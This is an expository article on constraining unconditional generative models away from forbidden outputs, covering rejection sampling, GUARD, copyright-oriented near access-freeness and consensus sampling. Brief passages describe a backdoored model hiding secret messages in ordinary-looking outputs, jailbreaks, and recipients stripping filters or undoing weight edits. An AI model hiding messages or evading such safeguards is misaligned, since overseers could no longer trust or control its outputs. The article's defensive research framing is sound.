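# Steering Unconditional Generative Models Away from Forbidden Outputs

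## What does it mean to forbid part of what a generator can produce?

A generative model is a computer program, today usually a neural network, that learns from examples and produces new items resembling them, such as photographs, recordings, passages of text, proteins or molecules. Most people use these models by typing a request, called a prompt, and getting back something that fits it. But many models also run without a prompt, taking random numbers as input and returning a different sample each time. This is called unconditional generation. A prompted system can prevent some forbidden outputs by inspecting requests and declining them, but an unconditional model receives no request, so the restriction has to act on the sampling procedure, on the weights (the learned numbers that define the network) or on the finished sample.

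A trained model, together with the procedure that draws outputs from it, is a generator or sampler, and it defines a probability distribution p over all possible outputs. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe training as fitting this distribution to the unknown distribution behind the examples, and generation as drawing from the result. The space of outputs is very large. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, writes a colour image as an array of height × width × 3 numbers, and treats videos, sound and molecular structures in much the same way. A picture 256 pixels square is therefore a list of 196,608 numbers, and nearly all such lists look like static. A good generator concentrates its probability on the tiny part of the space that resembles the data, but some of the outputs there may be unwelcome.

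### From random numbers to outputs

The main families of generative model look very different, but Bondar, Trembovetskvi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep generative models as the probability transformation functions* that each learns a function that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) generates an output in a single pass. A network G takes a vector z of random numbers, usually from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and computes an output G(z). During training, a second network, the discriminator, scores items for how likely they are to be real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to separate real items from generated ones and updating G to raise the scores of its outputs. A GAN has no explicit formula for p(x), as Lai and colleagues point out, so we can sample from it but can't look up how probable a given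 picture is.

Training a diffusion model adds Gaussian noise to real examples in small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to undo those steps. To generate an output, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. One common version follows the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability at the current noise level and points towards more probable outputs. Flow models learn a velocity for every point and time, and the sampler follows it from a random starting point to a finished output. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) treats both as ways of carrying probability from a simple distribution to that of the data, with fresh randomness added along the way only in a diffusion. Under mild conditions, every diffusion has a matching flow with the same distribution at each moment. In both kinds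 of model, the sample passes through many intermediate states before it is finished, which is useful for anyone who wants to intervene.

Autoregressive language models build text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole text is a product, p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. At each position the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The sampler draws a token, appends it and repeats. In the unconditional case, the only initial input is a marker for the start of the text. p(x) is easy to compute for any particular text. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) conclude that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can make a sentence rare but can never eliminate it, because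 the softmax never returns an exact zero.

### Why there is nothing to refuse

A chatbot can refuse to explain how to make a poison because the prompt shows what the user wants before any answer exists. An unprompted sampler has no request to refuse. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) includes a GAN trained on face photographs without class labels, whose only input is noise. The same work also trains a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. That model takes the category as a second input, so an operator could at least decline to run it for one of the ten, which isn't possible with the face model. Similarly, a chemist who draws ten thousand candidate compounds from a molecule sampler never asks for a poison, and any that turns up came from the same kind of random vector as everything else in the batch. Someone can discard the poison, but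 only after the generator has produced it.

Early language models could produce toxic text even without a prompt. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports tests of five models given only their start-of-sentence token. The expected highest toxicity score among 100 GPT-2 samples was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for most of the five models it passed 0.9 within 1,000 samples. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a study of the Gopher models, found that the toxicity of unprompted samples was low and did not rise with model size. These findings are compatible because a model whose samples usually score low can still produce rare toxic ones, which will appear with enough sampling. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) describes potential safety and privacy risks in what more recent models write under minimal prompting, which is close to unconditional generation but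 not identical.

In *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models*, Kong and Chaudhuri (2023) distinguish unconditional models, for which one must specify a set of forbidden outputs, from prompted models, for which they specify a set of prompts very likely to lead to undesirable content. They acknowledge that a harmless prompt, such as a request for a picture of a day in the park, could very rarely still produce something violent, and that their method does not address such cases. Controlling prompts therefore leaves a small version of the unconditional problem unsolved.

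### The forbidden set and the target distribution

Let the forbidden set F be the outputs that must not appear. The forbidden mass p(F) is the probability that one sample lands in F. Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, call this quantity invalidity and estimate it as the fraction of 50,000 samples that fall in F. It depends heavily on the choice of F. For their GAN trained on handwritten digits, zeros made up about 11% of the output. For a GAN trained on celebrity faces, they forbade blurry faces with black hair and brown-haired faces wearing glasses, which together made up about 0.17% of the output.

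Driving the forbidden mass to zero is trivial if nothing else matters. A model that produces the same allowed sentence every time satisfies the constraint perfectly, as Kim and colleagues observe. The useful aim is to take out F and disturb the rest as little as possible, and the natural candidate is the original distribution conditioned on the output being allowed:

r(x) = p(x | x not in F) = p(x) / (1 − p(F)) for allowed x, and r(x) = 0 for x in F.

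This is the target distribution. Dividing by 1 − p(F) makes the remaining probabilities sum to one. It scales the probability of every allowed output by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them do not change. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model under which "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" is 100 times more likely than the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences are allowed, the first is still 100 times more likely under r, so the constraint preserves what the model learned about where potatoes were first cultivated.

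Papers define the target slightly differently. Kong and Chaudhuri restrict the data distribution, whereas Kim and colleagues restrict the model's distribution. The two targets are the same only if the model has learned the data distribution perfectly. Otherwise r, which is defined from the model's distribution, keeps the model's mistakes among allowed outputs.

To show that r disturbs p the least, one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate distribution q it is

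KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ),

with an integral in place of the sum when outputs are continuous. It is the average, over samples from q, of the logarithm of how much more probable q makes the sample than p does. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, and the order matters. Written the other way round, KL(p‖q) is infinite for every q that avoids F, provided p(F) is above zero, because p then has probability where q has none. Only KL(q‖p) can tell one constrained generator from another.

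Now take any q that puts no probability on F. On allowed outputs p(x) equals (1 − p(F)) · r(x), by the definition of r. Substituting this into the logarithm gives

log( q(x) / p(x) ) = log( q(x) / r(x) ) − log(1 − p(F)),

and averaging over samples from q gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖r) − log(1 − p(F)).

The last term is the same for every q. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero only when q is r. So r is the closest distribution to p among those that avoid F, and its distance from p is −log(1 − p(F)). Kim and colleagues prove this for language models. Blanke, Shamekh and colleagues (2025), in *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling*, state the corresponding result for samplers of continuous quantities, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) derives the same identity for densities. The result requires the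 allowed set to have positive probability under p, since otherwise there is nothing to rescale.

With natural logarithms, the target is about 0.01 from the original when the forbidden mass is 1%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 6.9 when it is 99.9%. The distance depends on nothing else about F, so it is the same for removing a blemish in the corner of a picture as for removing a recipe for a nerve agent, if the two are equally probable.

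The choice of KL matters because proportional rescaling is the only way to minimize KL here, but one of several ways to minimize total variation. Total variation, another common measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. Any q that avoids F is at least p(F) away from p by this measure. The rescaled distribution r achieves that minimum, but so does a generator that moves all the probability removed from F onto a single allowed picture. There is good reason to prefer KL here, since a generator that keeps returning the same picture is clearly a worse replacement for the original.

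Much of the difficulty in the subject lies in getting from a formula for r to a procedure for sampling from it.

### Three descriptions of the forbidden set

Mathematically, F is an exact set, but someone has to describe it to a machine. Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) distinguish three ways to describe it.

One way to specify what is forbidden is to give a finite set of examples, called a negation set. These might be pictures that someone has picked out as offensive, or training images deliberately scrambled to make them unrealistic. Examples are easy to collect, but forbidding only those exact images changes nothing, because a continuous sampler has zero probability of producing any of them. The examples must therefore represent a larger region, and something other than the examples must determine its boundary.

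A validity function avoids this. It is a rule v that returns 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one, and F is the set of outputs for which v returns 0. Kong and Chaudhuri give the example of a compiler, which reports whether generated code is free of syntax errors. This makes the boundary of F exact, and v classifies even outputs that nobody has seen. However, v does not indicate how close an invalid program came to being valid.

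The third form is a classifier with a threshold. A function f assigns each output a score between 0 and 1, where a low score means the output probably has the unwanted property, and F is the set of outputs with f(x) below a threshold τ. An offensive-text classifier is a typical case. A validity function is the special case in which f takes only the values 0 and 1 and τ is one half. A graded score carries more information, and if f is differentiable, a method can also use its gradient to see which changes to an output would move it out of F. However, F then depends on the choice of threshold. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, Kong and Chaudhuri forbade pictures that looked like several objects at once, and moving τ from 0.5 to 0.7 raised the unmodified model's forbidden mass from about 2.3% to about 17%. A trained classifier also makes mistakes, so F only approximates the set that people had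 in mind.

### Deleting training data is a different operation

Kong and Chaudhuri use a one-dimensional example to show why removing forbidden examples from the training data and retraining may not stop a generator from producing outputs in F. Work on machine unlearning, much of it prompted by privacy laws such as the European GDPR, aims for the same result as this retraining or an approximation that takes less computation.

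Suppose the original distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and every value at or beyond plus or minus 1.5 is forbidden. The forbidden mass is about 13.4%. If we delete the data in that region and refit a Gaussian to the rest by maximum likelihood, we take the mean and variance of the remaining data. With plenty of data, the mean stays at 0 and the variance falls to about 0.55, a standard deviation of 0.74. The limit of 1.5 is then just over two standard deviations from the centre, and about 4.3% of the refitted distribution still lies beyond it. In a thousand draws, the original generator produces about 134 forbidden values and the refitted one produces about 43, while the target distribution produces none.

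The refit also changes the relative probabilities of allowed values, which it was supposed to preserve. A value near 0 is about 1.6 times as likely as a value near 1 under the original distribution, and therefore under the target, but about 2.5 times as likely under the refitted Gaussian. The refitted Gaussian is still closer to the original than the target is, with a KL divergence of 0.07 compared with 0.14. This is consistent with the earlier result, which compares only distributions that assign zero probability to F.

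The failure comes from the learner, which can produce only Gaussians. Every Gaussian has tails, so no choice of data will bring the forbidden mass to zero. A large neural network is far more flexible, so the 4.3% figure should not be applied to it. But a network also fills in between and beyond its examples, which is the reason for using one, so it can still produce forbidden outputs after they are removed from its training data. Some forbidden outputs may not occur in the data at all, such as the blurred images and unnatural sounds that Kong and Chaudhuri say arise from the model itself. In their CIFAR-10 case, no training picture fell in F, so there was nothing to delete and retraining would have reproduced the same model.

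### What to compare

Blanke and colleagues judge constrained samplers by how far the samples violate the constraint, how biased the sampling is and how much computation it takes. These correspond to three of the four properties that matter for forbidden outputs. The forbidden mass left is the probability that a sample from the constrained generator still lies in F. Some methods reduce it to exactly zero for a given description of F, while others only make it small. Fidelity is closeness to the target distribution r, and it has to be judged separately, as the example of the model with one allowed sentence shows. It is also harder to measure because r is generally intractable, so researchers usually compare summary statistics of the samples with known or approximate values. The work required includes any retraining, the extra work for each sample and the number of times someone must run a checker.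 A checker is whatever rule, program, classifier or person decides whether an output is in F.

The remaining property is whether the safeguard stays in place after the weights are released. A filter that runs after the generator is a separate program, and Kong and Chaudhuri point out in both papers that a third party who receives the model can leave the filter out. A change to the weights is part of the model, so it is harder to discard, though it may still be reversible. In their 2023 paper, Kong and Chaudhuri describe how someone might undo one such edit to Stable Diffusion, a prompted image model, by recovering the original score from the edited one.

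## What does it cost to discard forbidden samples and draw again?

The simplest way to sample from the target distribution r is rejection sampling, which leaves the generator unchanged and discards any output in F. The sampler draws an output x from p and runs a checker on it. If x is allowed, the sampler releases it. Otherwise it discards x and draws again with fresh random numbers until an output passes.

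With a perfect checker, the released outputs follow r exactly. Take any allowed output x. The sampler releases x on the first draw with probability p(x). It releases x on the second draw if the first landed in F and the second is x, which has probability p(F) · p(x), and on the third with probability p(F)² · p(x). Adding these up gives

p(x) · (1 + p(F) + p(F)² + …) = p(x) / (1 − p(F)),

which is r(x). The argument needs only independent draws and some allowed probability to find. It makes no difference how the generator works inside, and the checker has to supply nothing more than a yes or a no.

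Each draw succeeds with probability 1 − p(F), so each released sample takes 1/(1 − p(F)) draws on average. If 1% of outputs are forbidden, that is 1.01 draws, or about one extra draw per hundred released samples. The digit GAN whose zeros made up 11% of its output would need 1.12. If only 1% of outputs are allowed, the average is 100 draws, but the number varies widely, and about one time in twenty the first 300 draws all fail. The logarithm of the average number of draws is −log(1 − p(F)), which is the KL divergence of r from p derived earlier. Rejection therefore needs many draws only when the constraint moves the distribution a long way.

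### What an imperfect checker lets through

Real checkers make two kinds of mistake. The miss rate m is the share of forbidden outputs that the checker passes, and the false-alarm rate a is the share of allowed outputs that it rejects. A single draw is forbidden and passes with probability p(F) · m. It is allowed and passes with probability (1 − p(F)) · (1 − a). The sampler releases nothing else, so the forbidden share of what it releases is

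p(F) · m / ( p(F) · m + (1 − p(F)) · (1 − a) ).

With a forbidden mass of 1%, a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, about 0.05% of released samples are forbidden. The checker cuts the forbidden share almost twentyfold and requires 1.03 draws per release on average. A service that releases a billion samples would still send out roughly 500,000 forbidden ones, compared with ten million without the checker.

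The same checker does far worse when most outputs are forbidden. At a forbidden mass of 99%, it still misses 5% of forbidden outputs, and about 83% of the released samples are forbidden. The process also looks misleadingly efficient, at 17 draws per release instead of the 100 needed with a perfect checker, because most of the samples it accepts are forbidden.

More computation does not help, because every release has the same chance of being a miss. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this point about language models prompted to write programs until one passes a set of unit tests. They drew at least 200 programs per task on one benchmark, kept those that passed its original tests, and ran them against a much larger hidden set. Programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Some of these models could not have matched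 a single GPT-4o attempt with any number of tries. The formula predicts such a gap even if the tests miss the same share of every model's bad programs, because a weaker model writes more of them. When Stroebl and colleagues also penalized each faulty program released, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero.

False alarms also change the mix of released samples, an effect the formula leaves out. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same output, wrongly rejected outputs are never released. If its 2% of false alarms fall mostly on medical illustrations, those largely disappear from the released samples, and everything else becomes slightly more common. The miss rate depends on which forbidden outputs the generator tends to produce, so a rate measured on someone else's test set may not apply.

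### Why anyone uses another method

When forbidden outputs are rare and the checker is fast and accurate, anything more elaborate than rejection is hard to justify. The other methods exist because one of these conditions fails, or because of how people distribute and use the generator.

Kong and Chaudhuri warned that recipients of published weights can leave the filter out. Some checkers are also slow, and rejection needs at least one check per released sample, however rare F is. A reviewer who spends a minute on each picture would need almost two years, working day and night, to check a million. Chat services often display text as the model writes it, so the user may have read most of an answer before a checker has seen all of it. The operator can hold the text back until the check is finished, but then the user has to wait. The problem is worse when an agent takes actions that it cannot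 undo.

Some constraints forbid nearly all of the generator's samples, so rejection takes many draws to find an allowed one. For token sequences, an adaptive method called CARS reduces the number of discarded draws by ruling out beginnings already known to break the constraint. Another approach is to train the generator to produce forbidden samples less often.

### GUARD: train first, then reject

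GUARD, Kim and colleagues' version of this approach, trains a second model q, the proposal, to imitate the target r, and then applies rejection sampling to q instead of p. Everything it releases still passes the checker. However, the released distribution g is q restricted to allowed outputs, which generally differs from r.

One equation describes the trade. Let A be the acceptance rate, the probability that a sample from q is allowed. On allowed outputs g(x) = q(x)/A, by the same sum as before, so log(r(x)/q(x)) equals log(r(x)/g(x)) − log A. Averaging over samples from r gives

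KL(r‖q) = KL(r‖g) − log A.

The first term on the right measures the loss of fidelity and the second measures wasted draws. Neither can be negative, so training that makes the left side small keeps both small. Plain rejection is the case q = p, where the fidelity loss is zero and only the wasted-draws term remains.

Kim and colleagues compared three ways to obtain q. The first prompts the original model to respect the constraint. The second fine-tunes the model on those of its own samples that pass, but when few pass there is little to train on. The third, distributional policy gradient, draws samples from the current q, weights each by r(x)/q(x), and adjusts q's parameters to make the allowed samples more probable. As q improves, more of its samples pass and the training signal gets stronger. The best results came from using samples from the prompted model to start this training.

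In GUARD's first test, Gemma-2B, a small language model, generated 30-token texts unconditionally, from only a start marker, and each text had to contain the string "amazing". Only 0.23% of the original model's texts did, so plain rejection needed about 435 draws per accepted text. GUARD raised the acceptance rate to 41.6%, or 2.4 draws per accepted text, with a KL(r‖g) of 0.633. A crude sampler that forced "amazing" into the last position whenever it had not yet appeared had a KL(r‖g) of 6.06. Prompting alone gave a high acceptance rate but a poor match to r, with less varied texts that tended to use the word near the beginning. Training GUARD took 800,000 draws. Because it then needs about 432 fewer draws per accepted text than plain rejection, it uses fewer draws overall after roughly 1,850 texts, not counting the computation for updating the weights.

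The second test used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories. Given a gloomy opening, the model had to finish with a sentence that a sentiment classifier scored above 0.98 for positivity. Acceptance rose from 0.5% to 30.6%. Unlike a search for "amazing", a trained classifier can make mistakes. Because the original model so rarely produces allowed outputs, many accepted samples could be failures even if the classifier misses only a small share of the forbidden ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD can still produce undesirable outputs if the checker does not capture the real requirement.

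GUARD saves little when F is rare. If 1% of outputs are forbidden, a perfect proposal would save one draw in a hundred, and Kim and colleagues themselves recommend plain rejection when the acceptance rate is high enough. GUARD also doesn't solve the problem of published weights, because the trained proposal in the "amazing" test still broke the constraint in 58% of its samples, and only the rejection step removed them.

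### Near access-freeness: rejecting what a safe model would not produce

Some forbidden sets have no practical checker. Nobody can list every image that a court would find too similar to some copyrighted photograph. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, replace the checker with a comparison between models. For each copyrighted work C they take a safe model, one whose training data did not include C and which could therefore reproduce C only by coincidence. A generator p is k-near access-free if, for every C, no output is more than 2ᵏ times as probable under p as under the safe model for C. Summing over all the outputs that resemble C gives

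p(resembles C) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(resembles C).

The bound holds whatever "resembles" means, since it applies to any set of outputs.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two parts, with each work in only one of them, and train a model on each part. The safe model for a work C is whichever of the two models, q₁ or q₂, was not trained on C. If a work can appear in up to three training items, the method needs four parts instead of two.

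An unconditional example shows why the comparison works. Suppose q₁ produces one memorized work half the time, q₂ produces a different one half the time, and both otherwise sample from the same common distribution. The CP-Δ sampler gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of q₁(y) and q₂(y), so it returns exactly the common distribution and never reproduces either memorized work. But CP-Δ is hard to implement for models of whole texts or images, as *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) also points out.

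The more practical algorithm, CP-k, is a form of rejection sampling. It starts from a model p, which may have trained on all the data, draws an output y, and accepts it only if

log₂( p(y) / q(y) ) ≤ k for both q₁ and q₂.

A memorized work fails this test because the model that never saw it gives it a very low probability. If ν is the share of draws that CP-k accepts, the resulting sampler is near access-free with parameter k + log₂(1/ν). It needs 1/ν draws on average, and its total variation distance from p is at most 1 − ν. Lowering the threshold k makes the test stricter but also lowers ν, which increases the log₂(1/ν) term in the guarantee. Operators can't calculate ν exactly, so they have to estimate it from repeated runs.

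The guarantee depends on how the training data is split. If a work appears in both parts, perhaps as a parody or a long quotation, neither q₁ nor q₂ is a safe model for it. CP-k must also compute probabilities, which excludes GANs. Finally, q₁ and q₂ must overlap, because if no output is possible under both, CP-k rejects every sample and never stops.

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k with diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 plus many copies of two extra images, which made up about 2% of the training set. With k = 500, CP-k rejected 3.5% of draws, and none of 2,000 released images was a copy. The log-ratios formed two separate clusters, one containing exactly the copies, so a threshold could easily separate them. Works that a model has memorized less strongly may be harder to separate. The formal bound allows p to exceed the safe model's probability by a factor of about 2⁵⁰¹. This is harmless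 for an exact copy, because Vyas and colleagues estimate its probability under the safe model at around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, but they give no such estimate for images that are merely similar.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can still output their training data verbatim. In one construction, for CP-Δ, the training algorithm indexes each work by a description of its ideas, and a prompt containing those ideas retrieves the work with certainty. This is consistent with the theorem, because the parameter it guarantees depends on the prompt and is too large to be meaningful for these prompts. The same construction applied to CP-k yields a sampler that sometimes never terminates.

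The other construction satisfies the definition for a fixed k, however small. Each answer is nearly indistinguishable from coin flips, but a user who collects enough answers can reconstruct the whole dataset. An unconditional model could leak its training data in the same way by returning a random position in the data and a guess at the bit stored there that is right slightly more than half the time. No single output would resemble a protected work, so a rule applied to each output separately would reject none of them.

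These constructions are contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still protect people in many natural settings. Cohen also collects more ordinary objections. Lawyers have pointed out that it is no defence to say one would have copied the work from somewhere else, and separating works cleanly across a large model's training data is probably infeasible. Publishing the weights also remains a problem, since the resulting model may, according to Vyas and colleagues, include a full description of its training data.

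Later work makes the comparison while the text is being generated. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) blends the next-token probabilities of a risky model with those of a safe one, keeping the divergence from the safe model within a chosen budget. It discards no finished outputs, but the direct token-by-token version requires both models to use the same vocabulary.

### Consensus sampling: when nobody knows which model is safe

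CP-k relies on knowing which model is safe for which work. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that s of n models are safe, without knowing which. They are mainly concerned with harm that inspecting an output cannot reveal, such as a secret message encoded in an ordinary-looking picture. Such a picture is much more probable under the model that encodes the message than under the others.

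In each round, the algorithm picks one of the n models at random, draws an output y from it, and computes the probability of y under all n. It accepts y with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all n probabilities).

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains and returns no output.

In any round, the probability of drawing y is the average of the probabilities that the n models assign to it. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability gives the probability of releasing y, which is the average of the s smallest of those n probabilities. That average cannot exceed the average over the s safe models, whichever they are. So if the safe models produce something unsafe with average probability ε, one round releases something unsafe with probability at most ε, and R rounds do so with probability at most Rε. This bound holds for every possible unsafe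 set at once, so nobody has to define one.

To be useful, the algorithm must also avoid abstaining too often. It abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the chance that a round ends in acceptance. To keep Z away from zero whatever the other models do, Kalai and colleagues need a majority of the models to be safe and the safe ones to overlap. Suppose two of three models are safe, and the smaller of their two probabilities for each output, summed over all outputs, is 0.2. This sum is their overlap, and it makes Z at least 0.1. Ten rounds could still end in abstention 35% of the time, and getting below 1% could take 44 rounds. The risk doesn't keep growing with R, though, because it also can't exceed ε/Z, which is at most ten times ε here.

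Fidelity means something different for this algorithm because its accepted outputs follow a distribution proportional to the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to each output, rather than the target distribution of any one model. This suppresses anything that only one model would produce, including a brilliant answer.

Kalai and colleagues tested unconditional generation on 64-bit strings, using two nearly uniform safe sources and a third that hid a message in secret positions. Consensus sampling suppressed long messages much more strongly than short ones, as the theory predicts, because a safe source produces a one-bit message by accident half the time. They also tested prompted image generation with the model Janus-Pro-7B, where one of three sources encoded a fictitious credit card number. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number,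 and abstentions fell from 37% with one round to none with four. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate reaches 12%. The two safe sources were the same model sampled twice, so they overlapped perfectly, and the experiment did not test the assumption most likely to fail, which is that safe sources overlap enough.

The overlap between independently trained language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the text, in which case the algorithm would abstain almost every time on a long answer. Short or tightly specified outputs, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula, are more promising. Consensus sampling is well suited to guarding against a backdoor planted in one model, but a jailbreak that works on every model violates its assumption that some of the models are safe.

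*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. It stores the rejected candidates and, if all R rounds fail, releases one of the better-supported ones. The paper reports gains in robustness and usefulness, but its risk bound has an extra term: the chance that all R rounds fail, (1 − Z)ᴿ, times the chance that the fallback output is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible but also limits R to the number of models. With five models, five rounds and Z = 0.1, the sampler would use the fallback 59% of the time.

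## How good can a checker of outputs be, and how often must it be asked?

Rejection sampling runs a checker on every output the generator produces. If each check is slow or expensive, it might save time or money to run the checker only during training, to get a generator that rarely produces outputs in F without further checks. The number of checks needed during training depends heavily on what kind of generator the training is allowed to return. This approach also assumes that the checker gives correct answers, and for some forbidden sets no such program can exist, or none that runs in a reasonable time.

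### Learning from valid examples and a checker

*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical model of this kind of training. It starts from the problem that a generator fitted only to good examples can still produce nonsense when no member of the model family matches the data exactly. One example is a model that writes formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, choosing each character based only on the previous few. It can't keep track of long nested expressions, so the version that fits the data best will sometimes leave a brace open. A version that never nests braces would fit the data less well, but all its formulas would compile. A learner can't tell which formulas fail from the examples alone, but it can find out by running a compiler.

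The learner can draw examples from the true data distribution P, all of them valid, and it can submit any output to a checker that answers "valid" or "invalid". It also has a family Q of candidate models. The loss of a model q measures how poorly q accounts for the data. A typical choice is the average of log(1/q(x)) over the data, capped at a maximum M so that one outlier cannot dominate. The benchmark is q\*, the member of Q with the lowest loss among those that never produce an invalid output. The learner must return a model q̂ with

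Loss(q̂) ≤ Loss(q\*) + ε₁ and q̂(F) ≤ ε₂.

The first condition only requires the learner to do about as well as the best valid model in the family, which is a weaker standard of fidelity than closeness to the target distribution r. The second condition limits the forbidden mass but allows a small amount, because no finite number of checks can establish that the mass is exactly zero.

A proper learner must return a member of Q. For a neural network, this means returning new weights for the same architecture. An improper learner may return any sampler, including a member of Q with a filter attached.

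### Why proper learning can take exponentially many checks

In Hanneke and colleagues' proof of their lower bound, each output is a list of d zeros and ones, which we can read as a recipe that uses some of d ingredients. Each training example contains a single ingredient, and all d are equally common. A hidden set contains one third of the ingredients. A recipe is valid if and only if it has fewer than d/6 ingredients or all of its ingredients are in the hidden set.

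Each model in Q is uniform over a box, which allows a range of values for each coordinate independently. Any box that covers two or more of the training examples corresponds to a choice of ingredients, and the model includes each chosen ingredient in a mixture with probability one half. The loss is the fraction of training examples that the model can never produce. The box for the hidden list is always valid and has a loss of 2/3.

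To get within 1/(2d) of that loss, another box must also include at least d/3 ingredients. Suppose one of them is not on the hidden list. That ingredient is in half of the mixtures, and more than a quarter of all mixtures both contain it and are large enough to be invalid. A learner whose output may be at most a quarter invalid must therefore find the hidden list exactly.

The training examples don't help, because they contain every ingredient equally often. Checks on mixtures with fewer than d/6 ingredients or more than d/3 don't help either, because the smaller mixtures are always valid and the larger ones always invalid. Checks on sizes in between give very little information. Hanneke and colleagues construct a collection of e^(d/216) possible hidden lists, any two of which share fewer than d/6 ingredients. A mixture of d/6 or more ingredients fits inside at most one of these lists, so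 a check can eliminate only one candidate at a time. With 10,000 ingredients, there are more than 10²⁰ candidates.

This bound is on the number of answers needed from the checker, so a faster algorithm or unlimited training data would not lower it. It does depend on the restriction to boxes, because an improper learner could return a sampler of single ingredients that matches the data perfectly and is always valid.

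### An improper learner that needs far fewer

For the general case, Hanneke and colleagues give an improper algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, an optimizer finds the model in Q that best fits the data among those that give zero probability to every invalid output found so far. The algorithm then draws a batch of samples from this model and checks them all. If every sample is valid, it returns the model. Otherwise, it adds the invalid samples to its negation set and begins another round.

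With a problem like the hidden list, this could continue almost indefinitely. The algorithm therefore stops after R = 32M/ε₁ rounds and builds a sampler from the models it has found. It picks one round i at random. The sampler draws an output from that round's model and releases it only if the model from some later round could also have produced it. Otherwise, it releases a fixed output known to be valid.

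Agreement with a later model is good evidence of validity because of how the algorithm chose that model. The batches are large enough that if a model shares more than ε₂/R of the invalid probability in round i, the negation set almost certainly contains an invalid output which that model could produce. The optimizer cannot select such a model later. Each later model therefore shares at most ε₂/R, and because there are fewer than R of them, the total stays below ε₂.

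The filter also removes some valid outputs. But the filter from round i removes a training example only if i is the last round whose model can produce that example, and each example has at most one such round. The filter from a randomly chosen round therefore removes at most 1/R of the data on average, and each removed example adds at most M to the loss.

The number of checks grows like

M² · log|Q| / (ε₁² · ε₂),

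where |Q| is the number of candidate models. With M = 10, ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.001 and a million candidates, this is about 140 million checks, ignoring constant factors. A reviewer who spends a minute on each would need more than 260 years. Plain rejection uses roughly one check per released sample when F is rare, so on these figures learning saves checks only after about 140 million releases.

The algorithm also needs an optimizer that can find the best model avoiding a given list of outputs, and a way to tell whether a model could produce a given output. Neither is easy with a large neural network. Q must contain at least one model that never produces anything invalid, which rules out a family of ordinary softmax language models. Hanneke and colleagues give a second algorithm for such families that does nearly as well as the best model whose forbidden mass is at most a chosen α. The number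 of checks then grows like M³(log|Q|)²/(ε₁³ε₂³), ignoring a further logarithmic factor. They left open whether the computing time can also be kept manageable.

### Conditions that reduce the number of checks

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, identify two situations in which validity is cheaper.

If Q contains the true distribution P and training minimizes the uncapped log-loss, the learner needs no checks. The training examples are all valid, which is evidence against any model that often produces invalid outputs. If a model produces forbidden outputs 0.1% of the time, the chance that 10,000 draws from it are all valid is about 1 in 22,000. The number of examples needed grows like log|Q| / min(ε₁², ε₂), where ε₁ now limits the total variation distance from P. In the worst case, no proper learner can succeed reliably with fewer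 than 1/(8ε₂) examples. To guarantee a low log-loss as well, Rittler and Chaudhuri mix in a small amount of the uniform distribution, since the log-loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something in the data.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the family contains the true distribution. It also assumes that training minimizes the log-loss, which GAN training does not do. Its guarantee therefore does not apply to a model like Kong and Chaudhuri's CIFAR-10 GAN, which produced forbidden pictures even though its training data contained none.

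In the other situation, the boundary of F is simple. Suppose we know that the correct rule belongs to a class of rules with VC dimension D. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that rules in the class can divide into valid and invalid in every possible way. Boxes in d dimensions, for example, have a VC dimension of 2d. Rittler and Chaudhuri train a model in the usual way and check samples from it. They then filter the model's output with a rule from the class that accepts the training examples and agrees with all the checker's answers.

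If every model with a low loss produces valid outputs at least a constant share of the time, this takes about D · log(1/ε₂)/ε₂ checks. Neither the number of candidate models nor ε₁ appears in the formula. With D = 200 and ε₂ = 0.001, that is about 1.4 million checks, again ignoring constants, or a hundredth of the earlier figure.

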